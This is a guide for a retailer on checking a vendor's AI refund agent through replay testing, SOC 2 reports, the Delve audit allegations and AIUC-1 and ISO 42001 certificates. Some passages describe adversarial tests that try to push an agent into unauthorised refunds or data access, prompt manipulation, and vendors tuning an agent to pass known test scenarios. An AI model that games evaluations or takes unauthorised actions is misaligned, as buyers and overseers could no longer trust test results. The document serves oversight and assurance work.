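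The retailer's best method is to compare the agent with its own past behaviour, as Leshin and colleagues do, but on saved customer cases. When the retailer accepts a version, it replays 200 cases about damaged goods through a test copy and records what the agent does in each. It repeats this every week and after every announced change. Suppose the accepted version asked for a photograph in 60 of the 200 cases, and this week's version asks in 90. If the agent had not changed, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons, so something has probably changed.

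Habits like this reveal a change much sooner than errors do. If the agent's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the same 200 cases would contain about four errors instead of two, and the retailer couldn't distinguish that increase from chance. The retailer can use the comparison to decide when to check again, but not to determine whether the new behaviour is better or worse, or whether the model, the instructions or the serving software caused it.

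A vendor could keep the accepted model in the test copy and use a cheaper one for customers, so the retailer should track the same habits in its production records. These records are harder to interpret because customers' requests change with the season, but if the agent starts asking for photographs more often in production and not in the replay, the retailer should ask the vendor to explain the difference. The retailer can also ask the vendor to let an auditor run the log-probability or border-input test on the underlying model.

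### Which changes trigger which checks

The contract already requires a replay after any change and a new shadow run after a major one. The retailer and the vendor still have to agree what counts as major, and which other checks to repeat:

| Change | Checks before full release |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Full replay, a one-week shadow run and tests of rare, costly situations |
| Compression, serving software or hardware | Full replay, comparing tool calls with the accepted version; a shadow run if they differ |
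| System prompt, reasoning effort or other settings | Full replay and tests of rare, costly situations, then release to 10% of customers |
| New tool or wider permissions | Tests in a copy of the system of everything the tool makes possible, a shadow run, a check that the log records its use, and a low spending limit at first |
| Returns policy or other reference documents | Replay of the affected cases, after staff have written new correct answers |
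| Change to a guardrail or spending limit | Tests of the actions it should block, and of ordinary requests it should allow |
| Unexplained change in behaviour | The same checks as for a new model, with a lower spending limit until the vendor explains it |

After any of these changes, the error count and the AI judge's human labels also start afresh, as for every new version.

The row on system prompts covers even one-line edits because one added instruction helped make Claude Code worse. According to InfoQ, Anthropic now runs broader tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and releases changes gradually.

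The vendor should make urgent changes, such as fixing a security hole, at once, and the retailer can lower the agent's spending limit until the checks are done. Returning to an earlier version also needs a quick replay, because the tools and documents may have changed since the retailer accepted that version.

The retailer should compare each new version with both the previous one and the one it originally accepted. If ten updates each add 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, no comparison with the previous version is likely to show a problem, but an agent that started at 0.5% will have reached 1.5%.

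## Reading a SOC 2 report from an agent vendor

The retailer can't see everything at the vendor that affects its agent. An engineer might rewrite the agent's instructions without approval, or a former employee might still have a login. The retailer can negotiate the right to send in its own auditor, but a vendor with hundreds of customers will usually offer a SOC 2 report instead. The report gives an independent accountant's opinion on the vendor's controls, which are the rules and mechanisms meant to prevent or catch problems.

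### How the examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign the report. The vendor describes its system, lists its controls, and signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. The tests follow the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories:

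- security, meaning protection against unauthorised access;
- availability, meaning that the system is running when customers need it;
- processing integrity, meaning that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised;
- confidentiality, which concerns business secrets;
- privacy, which concerns personal information.

Security is the base of every report, and the vendor chooses whether to add any of the other four.

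A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six or 12 months, and lists each test with its result. A vendor that wrote a rule on 30 March requiring a supervisor to approve large refunds could get a clean Type I report dated 31 March, even if no supervisor had ever approved one.

A SOC 2 report provides an opinion, not a certificate, though vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The opinion covers only the controls in scope and the stated period, as Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* explains.

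The most useful part of a Type II report is the list of tests. The retailer's vendor might supply one with these entries:

| Control | Accountant's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software holds any refund above $200 until a supervisor approves it | Inspected the setting, then checked the approval records of 25 refunds above $200 | No exceptions |
| A second engineer approves every change to the agent's instructions | Checked the approval records of 25 changes | One change had no second approval |
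| Managers review the agent's accuracy every month | Asked the quality manager | No exceptions |

The first result is good evidence, mainly because the software enforces the rule. If the accountant confirms that the setting was on and nobody changed it during the period, the 25 refunds are a useful extra check. By themselves they would be much weaker evidence, since a clean sample of 25 is compatible with up to 11% of large refunds lacking approval. The sample also comes from all the vendor's customers. If the retailer accounts for 2% of the large refunds, there is a 60% chance that none of the 25 were its own.

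The second result is an exception, a case where the control did not work as described. One failure in 25 is compatible with up to about 18% of changes going out unapproved. The accountant may still give a clean ("unqualified") opinion after deciding that the vendor met the criterion overall, perhaps because another control would have caught a bad change. If the failure is serious enough, the accountant gives a qualified opinion, which names the problem, or an adverse one, which rejects the vendor's statement. The retailer therefore can't assume from a clean opinion that the tests found no exceptions.

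The third result is very weak evidence because the accountant only questioned the person responsible. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on this kind of questioning.

### Controls that belong to somebody else

The vendor probably rents its model from an AI company and its servers from a cloud provider. It can leave these suppliers out of the examination through a carve-out. The description then names each supplier's service and lists what the vendor relies on it to do, but the accountant doesn't test the supplier's own controls. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the examination also covers the supplier's controls, but the supplier has to cooperate.

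A carve-out is normal for a large cloud provider that has its own SOC 2 report. It would be more worrying for a call centre whose workers finish the agent's conversations, as Presto's off-site workers did with drive-through orders. The retailer should ask for each important supplier's report and check that it covers the same months as the vendor's report and includes the controls the vendor assumes the supplier has.

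The report also lists controls left to the customer, called complementary user entity controls. For example, the vendor may assume that the retailer sets the refund limit, chooses suitable supervisors and removes their logins when they leave. If a former supervisor can still approve refunds because nobody at the retailer removed the login, the retailer can lose money even though the vendor's control worked as described. Each control on the list needs a named employee at the retailer who is responsible for it.

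Some vendors may use the list to make the customer responsible for the hardest job, checking the agent's accuracy. An entry such as "customers are responsible for reviewing the agent's decisions" means that the accountant gave an opinion on the assumption that someone at the retailer does this.

### What it can establish about refund decisions

With a clean Type II report, the retailer can reasonably believe that refunds above $200 needed approval throughout the period. The report doesn't show how often refund decisions were right. The agent could get 400 of its 8,000 monthly decisions wrong without causing an exception, if those 400 all involved amounts below $200. Even a large refund to the wrong person would pass this test if a supervisor had approved it.

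The retailer can check this control itself by taking every refund above $200 from its own payment ledger and having software look for the matching approval. The report is more useful for controls the retailer can't observe, such as who at the vendor can edit the agent's instructions or read customers' messages.

The processing integrity category may not cover wrong refunds, even though its definition includes the word "accurate". The AICPA's criteria cover controls over inputs, processing and outputs that help the vendor meet its own objectives. If the vendor's objective is to carry out the agent's instructions correctly, a payment system that sends a customer exactly the $180 the agent ordered has processed the refund accurately, even if the returns policy allowed only $80.

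The vendor can narrow this gap by writing into its service commitments the retailer's claim that under 1% of refund decisions will depart from the customer's returns policy. The accountant then has to consider the controls the vendor uses to keep that promise. Suppose the vendor's staff grade 628 random decisions every month. The accountant can check that they drew the sample properly, graded all of it and acted on the errors, and might regrade a few decisions. The retailer would then know that the vendor measures its error rate seriously. But the accountant's opinion would still be about the controls, so the retailer would have to ask for the monthly figures separately.

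An accountant can also test the error rate directly, under a different kind of engagement. *AI Accuracy*, from the accounting firm Sensiba, says that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were not built to validate an AI system's accuracy. It proposes an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which the accountant follows steps the client specified and lists the findings without giving an opinion. Sensiba sells these reports, but its description of the limits of SOC reports is fair. The retailer could specify the whole sampling procedure, from the complete list of decisions to the outside seed, and have people who know the returns policy do the grading.

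Accountants already check many nonfinancial figures. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, 73% of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023 had a third party check at least part of it. Accountants could also check a claim about an agent's error rate if it is as precise as the one in the retailer's contract.

### An order for reading the report

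The retailer should ask for the full report, probably under a confidentiality agreement, because SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know enough about the service to understand them. A badge on the vendor's website is no substitute, and neither is a SOC 3 report, a short public version that leaves out the detailed tests. A reader with limited time can take the full report in this order:

1. Scope. The description should name the refund agent, the tools it uses and any people who help it. A vendor may have an excellent report on its older chat software and none on the agent. The retailer also checks which of the five categories the vendor chose, and which suppliers it carved out.
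2. Period. A report for the year to 30 June 2026 doesn't cover a version of the agent that went live in September. Vendors often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed, but this is the vendor's own statement and no accountant has tested it.
3. Auditor. The retailer looks up the firm's licence and the results of its peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of its work. These records are easy to find: for Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the compliance software company Secureframe collected 24,041 of them and picked out 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.
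4. Test descriptions. The retailer picks the five or six controls it cares about most and reads how the accountant tested each one before looking at the result. "Inspected", "observed" and "repeated the calculation" are better signs than "asked".
5. Exceptions. For each one, the retailer asks what went wrong, whether it affected its own customers and what proves that the vendor has fixed it. The vendor's written replies usually appear in a part of the report that the accountant's opinion doesn't cover.

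Many exceptions are mundane. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which discusses a 2024 study of SOC reports, mentions companies that skipped a scheduled review of who had access to their systems, kept no record of the review, or let people review their own access. The study also found a new kind of exception, involving information the company itself had given the auditor. These exceptions deserve attention in an agent vendor's report. If the vendor gives the accountant an incomplete list of large refunds, even a random sample from that list may not represent all the large refunds.

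### Whether the rules cover AI

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria that deal with AI, and its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, says it is taking comments until mid-January. Articles from 2026 disagree about whether SOC 2 is changing to cover AI, partly because the AICPA has published several drafts. KPMG expects new AI criteria in *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for an online seminar. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* says the year's proposals leave the Trust Services Criteria alone, but this is true only of the drafts it describes, which concern the general standards for accountants' attestation work.

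The position in early December 2026 is this:

| Document | What it governs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Services Criteria of 2017, with guidance revised in 2022 | What the accountant tests the controls against | In force |
| New Trust Services Criteria, proposed in October 2026 | The same, with additions on AI | Open for comment until 15 January 2027; would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027 |
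| New description criteria, proposed in November 2026 | How the vendor describes its system | Proposed |
| New attestation standards, proposed in February and March 2026 | How accountants carry out attestation work in general | Comment period ended on 30 June 2026; would apply to engagements starting on or after 15 June 2029 |

According to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026), the AI subjects in the October draft include AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, the management of training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Several matter to the retailer. For instance, an accountant examining prompt manipulation might ask what the vendor does about customers who discover a phrase that triggers refunds. The November draft could matter as much to a buyer, because the description is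 where a vendor discloses or omits its agent. However, CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) presents that draft only as a proposal open for comment.

The additions on AI may change less than they appear to. They are "points of focus", which help the vendor and the accountant judge whether a criterion is met. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the current rules, a vendor's controls don't have to address every point. If the new criteria work the same way, a vendor with weak model monitoring could still get a clean report, as long as the accountant decided that its other controls were enough. Umesh's list also doesn't include any limit on an agent's error rate.

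A retailer buying in 2027 will probably receive a report under the old criteria, although the draft would let vendors adopt the new ones early. Accountants can also consider AI under the old criteria. KPMG's topics include when AI is relevant to an examination, how the vendor should describe it, and whether the audit team has the skills to assess it. The retailer can ask the vendor's auditor now whether its team has those skills.

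A more detailed extension is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Its first version, released in July 2025, sets out 243 control objectives in 18 areas. It builds on the group's older list of controls for cloud services and adds an area on model security. It also assigns controls to the company responsible, such as the model provider, the application developer or the customer, so the retailer can see who should handle anything the vendor has carved out.

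An accountant can test extra criteria like these in the same examination, which is often called "SOC 2+". The Alliance already has a programme that combines SOC 2 with its older cloud list. Asking for all 243 objectives would be expensive, so the retailer might choose a dozen, covering changes to the model, limits on the agent's tools and protection against manipulated prompts. The Alliance also publishes a questionnaire that vendors can fill in about themselves, so the retailer should find out whether an accountant tested the vendor's answers. Other extensions include ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC-1's developer has formed a partnership with the AICPA, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

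### The accusations against Delve

Better criteria won't help if nobody tests against them. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of companies obtain reports without real audits. Delve had raised $32 million the previous July and promised to make customers compliant in days. In *Delve*, the author, deepdelver (2026), says their employer was a customer, and that people at several customers compared notes after a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed clients' audit reports.

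The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without doing independent work. The author also says that Delve's software offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, ten standard risks to adopt as their own risk assessment, and three invented security incidents to accept as evidence of a drill. By the accusers' count, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, and 259 Type II reports showed no security incidents.

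According to the same post, Delve denied everything when customers asked about the leak and blamed jealous competitors. The post presents Delve's side only in the words of its author, an unhappy customer. The author's employer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, so if the account is true, the employer was misleading people too. The post adds that Delve reportedly changed its main auditor for ISO 27001, an international security standard, after the leak in December 2025.

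Some shared wording is normal, because every report follows the same criteria and accounting firms reuse standard paragraphs. Identical risks, tests and sample sizes would be much harder to explain, because a payroll company and a maker of voice agents face different risks.

The missing incidents are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the AICPA's rules require vendors to disclose only significant incidents, and an honest report will usually list none. If 5% of companies had an incident to disclose, the chance of finding none in 259 independent reports would be less than one in 500,000, but if only 1% did, it would be about 7%.

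A buyer normally has one report, not 494, but some of the alleged signs would still have been visible from outside:

- Delve's software published a page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. A buyer could have compared that page with the tests in the report. The author says that the employer's page claimed a penetration test, an attempt by hired hackers to break in, that never happened.
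- The policies described software for managing staff laptops, which the author says customers didn't need to have. A buyer could have asked to see it working.
- The price was low and fell fast. Delve's offer to the author's employer dropped from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test included. A vendor may not volunteer what it paid, but it can tell a buyer how many days the auditor worked and whom the auditor interviewed.

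None of these signs proves fraud, since efficient software should make an honest audit cheaper too. The retailer can also choose three controls from its vendor's report and ask to see the evidence for them on a video call. For example, if the vendor held a board meeting in April, it should be able to say who attended.

### What peer reviewers now look for

Accountants began to worry about rushed SOC 2 work before the accusations appeared. In May 2026, the AICPA issued new guidance to peer reviewers, which the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* summarises without naming Delve. The guidance says that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and that reviewers should also find out how the audit firm uses outside compliance software, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it tailors its work to each client.

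If the risk looks high, the reviewer may select about five of the firm's SOC 2 engagements, led by different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures can make the work "nonconforming", which means it falls short of professional standards in an important way. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review its finished work. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on.

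This should make template reports riskier for the firms that sign them, but it won't help a buyer quickly. Peer reviews normally happen every three years, and a report signed today may influence many purchases before anyone checks the firm. A pass also doesn't mean the reviewers looked at the retailer's vendor. If the retailer has SOC 2 reports from two suppliers that used the same auditor, it can copy the method on a small scale by comparing their test sections.

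### Other ways to game a report

A vendor can get a flattering report from an honest accountant by describing only the website where customers change their settings, and leaving out the agent and the people who help it. The accountant may test that website thoroughly and give an accurate opinion on it, but that opinion won't cover the agent. The retailer's contract can prevent this by requiring a Type II report whose description covers the agent, the people who help it and every supplier that handles conversations.

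The vendor can also write controls that are almost impossible to fail. One short meeting would satisfy "Management periodically reviews the agent's performance," for example. The retailer should ask for controls with a number and a consequence, such as requiring staff to grade 628 random decisions each month and tell customers within two days if more than 11 are wrong.

A vendor can also choose which months a report covers. If it commissions a report for April to June each year, it can call the report annual while leaving nine months untested, including the Christmas returns season. The retailer should ask for reports whose periods follow one another without a gap.

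A commercial tie between the auditor and a company that sells compliance software is the hardest problem to detect from the report itself. The Journal of Accountancy's article on SOC credibility describes software companies that refer customers to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and notes that some of the marketing alludes to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year. A firm that depends on these referrals has a reason to avoid disappointing the customers. High volume can also leave little time for each report. If ten examiners produce 2,000 reports a year, each report gets just over one day of one person's work.

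Compliance software isn't a bad sign by itself. It can collect records directly from the vendor's systems, which is quicker than gathering screenshots and may be more reliable. The retailer should ask the auditor who introduced the vendor, who chose the samples and wrote the tests, and whether anyone promised a deadline or a clean result before the work began.

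## Judging independent audits and certificates of the agent

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant tests the vendor's controls. An outside assessor can also test the agent itself by sending it requests and checking what it does with its tools. The assessor and the vendor first agree on which system to examine. The assessor then reads the system's documents, settings and logs, runs the tests and reports the failures. The vendor fixes what it can, and the assessor tests again. If the agent then meets a published standard, the vendor gets a certificate.

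Before relying on a certificate, the retailer should ask:

- Which agent and version did the assessor examine, with which tools and spending limits?
- Could the assessor see the agent's instructions, logs and staffing, or only its replies?
- Who wrote the tests, and had the vendor seen them before?
- Did the tests run on the live service or on a copy?
- Who chose the assessor, and who paid?
- When does the certificate lapse, and what would end it sooner?

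### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) calls it the only published standard designed specifically for agents that includes both independent certification and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Mindgard sells such testing.

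The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. AIUC included the text in the *Response to Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Each requirement lists controls that a vendor should have, and often supplemental ones that the vendor may add.

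One of AIUC's own examples is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence would come from several places:

- The vendor shows settings that restrict the agent to approved tools and check each instruction before it runs.
- It shows limits on how often the agent can act or how much it can spend.
- It produces records of the agent's tool calls.
- An outside tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its job.

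Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a certified agent might have a $500 spending limit and no supervisor checking anything below it.

Outside experts must repeat the tests of tool calls at least every three months, along with the tests for harmful replies, replies outside the agent's job, invented information, and other risks the vendor has listed for its product. The retailer could ask its vendor to add "refund to a card that didn't pay for the order" to that list, so that the quarterly tests cover it.

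### From scoping to certificate

Certification starts with scoping, which defines the agent's capabilities, design and where it will work. AIUC's staff then help the vendor fix any gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry group behind the AI Controls Matrix. Next, AIUC tests the agent in production, using scenarios such as attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe tool calls. An AIUC-accredited auditor examines the evidence for the controls, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

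The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter and a new audit every year. Mindgard says there are more than 5,000 test scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack, such as one manipulated prompt in several languages. If an agent passed 5,000 independent tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.06%. But if the tests consisted of 50 kinds of attack with 100 variants each, and results within each kind were fairly alike (a ρ of 0.5 in the design-effect formula for batches), they would provide about as much information as 99 independent tests, and the upper bound would be about 3%. Both bounds apply only to that mix of attacks, not to the retailer's ordinary refund requests.

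ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first vendor to be certified. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced its certificate in May after an audit by the cybersecurity firm Schellman. KPMG calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. In November, BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A buyer can ignore the word "first" in these announcements, since each company is first in a category that it has defined narrowly, and look instead at the scope of the certificate, which is more useful.

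### Whether anyone examines production records

Auditors do look at some production records. Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs AIUC-1 audits, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. This review can show, for example, that the agent's tool calls appear in the log.

None of the 51 requirements in AIUC's standard obliges an assessor to draw a random sample of customers' cases, work out the right answers and estimate an error rate. The closest is a requirement to monitor the agent's risks, which gives "sampling outputs for review" as an example. The vendor does this monitoring itself, and AIUC describes it as applying only "when selected". The standard also sets no maximum error rate, so an agent could pass every test and still get far more than 1% of refund decisions wrong.

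The logs may not be good enough for a later audit either. Vendors should record inputs, processing steps and outputs, but a full record of each tool call's details, its result and any human approval is supplemental, as are safeguards that reveal altered or missing records. Yet AIUC advised financial regulators to rely on this kind of detailed record and to treat a model's explanation of its own reasoning as unverified. The retailer should keep its contractual right to full trajectories even if the vendor is certified.

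### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

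AIUC also helps fix gaps, which adds to the problem because it then tests an agent it helped prepare. By contrast, Schellman says it works only as an assessor and doesn't advise its audit clients.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses if certified agents caused damage. In *AIUC $40m*, a blog post about the company's latest fundraising, Neely (2026) argues that insurers who have to price an agent's failures will discipline vendors faster than any written framework will.

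The argument has some force, since an insurer that keeps approving dangerous agents will eventually lose money on claims. But AIUC may not pay those claims itself. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may depend partly on losses. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC keeps $15,000. If the agent causes a $2 million loss, the partner pays the $2 million, while AIUC risks losing that customer's commission, any bonus for low losses and perhaps its relationship with the partner. AIUC therefore has a real incentive to avoid approving dangerous agents, but a much weaker one than if it paid the claims.

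Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to care about small mistakes. If the agent overpays 400 customers by $40 each in a month, the retailer loses $16,000, but no single mistake is large enough for a typical claim. The insurer would worry more about a leak of every customer's address. The retailer should ask who issues the vendor's policy, what it excludes, and whether the retailer would receive any of the payout.

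AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". If one set of tests misses a weakness, every buyer who relies on those tests will miss it too.

*AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA that combines the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. This may bring in more licensed accountants, who must follow the independence rules that *A new frontier* (Journal of Accountancy) presents as the profession's main qualification for evaluating AI. But if AIUC still runs the tests, using an independent auditor doesn't make them independent.

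### ISO 42001 certifies a management system

An assessor for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, checks whether the company has suitable policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A sample scope statement in Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* covers the management system that a fictional company uses to deploy, monitor and improve AI models on its platform. The statement gives no model version, list of tools or error rate.

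A vendor with a sound process for finding and dealing with errors could therefore hold an ISO 42001 certificate and still sell an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. The certificate is still useful, because a vendor that investigates incidents properly is more likely to fix a fault when the retailer reports one.

The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits after about 12 and 24 months, according to *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online guide. The guide says auditors use these yearly audits to look especially closely at AI systems added since the original certification. The retailer should check whether the auditors examined its agent, because the vendor may have launched it after the last audit.

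ISO 42001 has better oversight of its auditors than AIUC-1. A separate standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and outside organisations accredit those bodies. BSI, for instance, has accreditation from three of them. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but that accreditation comes from the company that owns the standard. The retailer can thus choose between a certificate with stronger oversight and one that gives more information about the agent. If the vendor has both, the retailer should read the scope of each.

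### Four levels of assurance

Two honest auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. They designed the levels for developers of the most advanced models, not for companies that build agents on other companies' models. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC.

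| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
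| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose the retailer's vendor says that nobody in a call centre edits the agent's replies. At the first level, an auditor might accept this statement and test the agent. At the second, the auditor would interview staff and read internal records. At the fourth, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden call centre, even if managers had coached the staff and falsified the records.

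Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels unworkable for both technical and organisational reasons. An auditor who can't trust the company needs other proof that the records are complete and that the examined model is the one in use. Remote attestation can provide part of this proof, but the prototype that tied a model to its audit was too slow for customer service. Audits this deep also require expertise in AI testing, security and governance, which a single firm may not have. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms work together, and they call for research and trial audits to make the higher levels practical.

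An AIUC-1 certificate probably comes closest to the first level. Its auditors see some internal material, but they examine an agent the vendor chose and rely heavily on evidence the vendor supplies. The retailer shouldn't take the certificate as proof that the vendor is honest.

### Certificates that expire when the agent changes

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

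Suppose the vendor passes a quarterly test on 1 June and changes the agent's model on 2 June. By the next test, on 1 September, the new model will have made about 24,000 refund decisions for the retailer under a certificate based on tests of the old one. If the finding applied only to the model version tested, it would lapse on 2 June, and the vendor would need a new test to restore it.

The proposal suits agent vendors because the retailer's log already records the version behind each trajectory. The auditor could list the version and settings that a finding depends on, and the retailer's software could compare them with the log every day. AIUC gives financial institutions similar advice. Its list of changes that should prompt reassessment resembles the retailer's, but adds new groups of customers and serious incidents. AIUC prefers to recheck only the affected parts if the vendor can show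 that the rest is unaffected.

AIUC-1 requires vendors to define which changes need formal approval, including changes of model, important changes to the agent's instructions and the removal of safeguards. For other changes, it gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of what is large enough to matter. The retailer needs a much lower threshold. A fall in the share of correct refund decisions from 99% to 90% would be just under 10%, but it would raise the number of wrong decisions from 80 a month to 800.

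The paper also recommends different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth. A new release or serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the service's behaviour and settings. An agent vendor can adopt this schedule, but a vendor that rents its model can't provide all the access the paper recommends, because it can't show an auditor how the supplier trained the model.

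### How a vendor could game a certificate

The easiest method is for the vendor to get a safer configuration certified than the one it sells. The vendor might submit an agent that can look up orders but not issue refunds, or one with a $20 limit, and later sell the retailer a version with a $500 limit. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. The retailer should compare the certificate's scope with its own configuration item by item. Its returns policy and order system will almost certainly be missing, because the assessor tested the agent before the retailer connected them.

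A vendor can also shop for a lenient auditor. At least four firms now offer AIUC-1 audits or have accreditation to do so: Schellman, BSI, Sensiba (2026), which gained full accreditation in November, and Coalfire (2026), which gained provisional accreditation in May. If a weak vendor has a 30% chance of satisfying each auditor, and the auditors judge independently, it has a 76% chance of satisfying at least one of the four. AIUC runs the technical tests itself whichever auditor the vendor hires, so shopping around can only get the vendor a more lenient review of its documents and controls.

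To discourage companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. The retailer can ask its vendor what it paid the auditor and AIUC, whether either also sells the vendor insurance or advice, and whether another auditor began the work and left. A vendor with an ordinary history should be able to answer these questions easily.

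Preparing for a known test is harder to detect. If the vendor has seen the scenarios, it can write an instruction for each one, and the agent will refuse those requests without becoming safer in general. The assessor can check for this by adding new scenarios. Suppose the agent fails four of 400 old scenarios and eight of 100 new ones. If both sets were equally difficult for the agent, eight or more of the 12 failures would fall among the new scenarios less than once in 1,000 audits. The new scenarios may simply be harder, so the assessor should also try both sets on agents whose developers have seen neither. AIUC updates its scenarios every quarter, so the retailer can ask for the agent's results on the latest additions alone.

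Finally, a vendor may go on displaying a badge after its certificate lapses. Since June 2026, companies have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in the Cloud Security Alliance's public STAR Registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Buyers can check there as well as on the vendor's website, but the mark is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that a certificate has lapsed. The retailer should confirm the certificate's dates with AIUC and ask for the latest quarterly results. Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, so the contract should require the vendor to report a failure within a few days.

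Under these remedies, the vendor still pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want researchers and companies to explore other ways to pay for audits, and buyers can try one themselves by sharing the cost. If 40 of the vendor's customers each contributed $2,500, they could commission a $100,000 audit, choose the auditor and receive the full report. They would still need the vendor's permission to examine its systems, which is easier to get before they sign a contract.

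Someone also has to check the auditors. The paper proposes a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could catch an auditor who approves every client, a pattern no single buyer can see. Until such a body exists, the retailer can ask AIUC how many applicants failed in the past year and how many withdrew.

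### What a certificate would settle for the retailer

Suppose the vendor has a current AIUC-1 certificate covering the same agent, model and refund tool that the retailer uses.

| What the retailer wants to know | Evidence from the certificate | What the retailer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have working limits on its tools? | Good, at the date of the last test | Its own refund limit and approval settings |
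| Does it resist people trying to manipulate it? | Good for the attacks tested | Tricks that exploit the retailer's returns policy |
| Are under 1% of refund decisions wrong? | Almost none | A random sample of production records |
| Does it resolve 80% of conversations without a person? | None | Staffing records, handovers and repeat contacts |
| Is the certified version still running? | Only if the certificate identifies the version | Version fingerprints in the log, and replay |

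The certificate can still save the retailer work. Thorough disguised tests of 20 situations would take the retailer about 400 hours. If the assessor tested eight of those situations on the same configuration and reported the number of attempts and failures for each, the retailer could run a few cases in each of the eight to confirm the results. It could then spend most of the 160 hours it had set aside for them on grading its own customers' refunds.

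## How regulators obtain evidence from agents in use

A vendor can refuse a buyer's audit and choose which version of its agent to have certified, but a regulator can sometimes require evidence. The four routes below differ in who must supply the evidence and how early it arrives.

| Route | Who supplies the evidence | When it arrives | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
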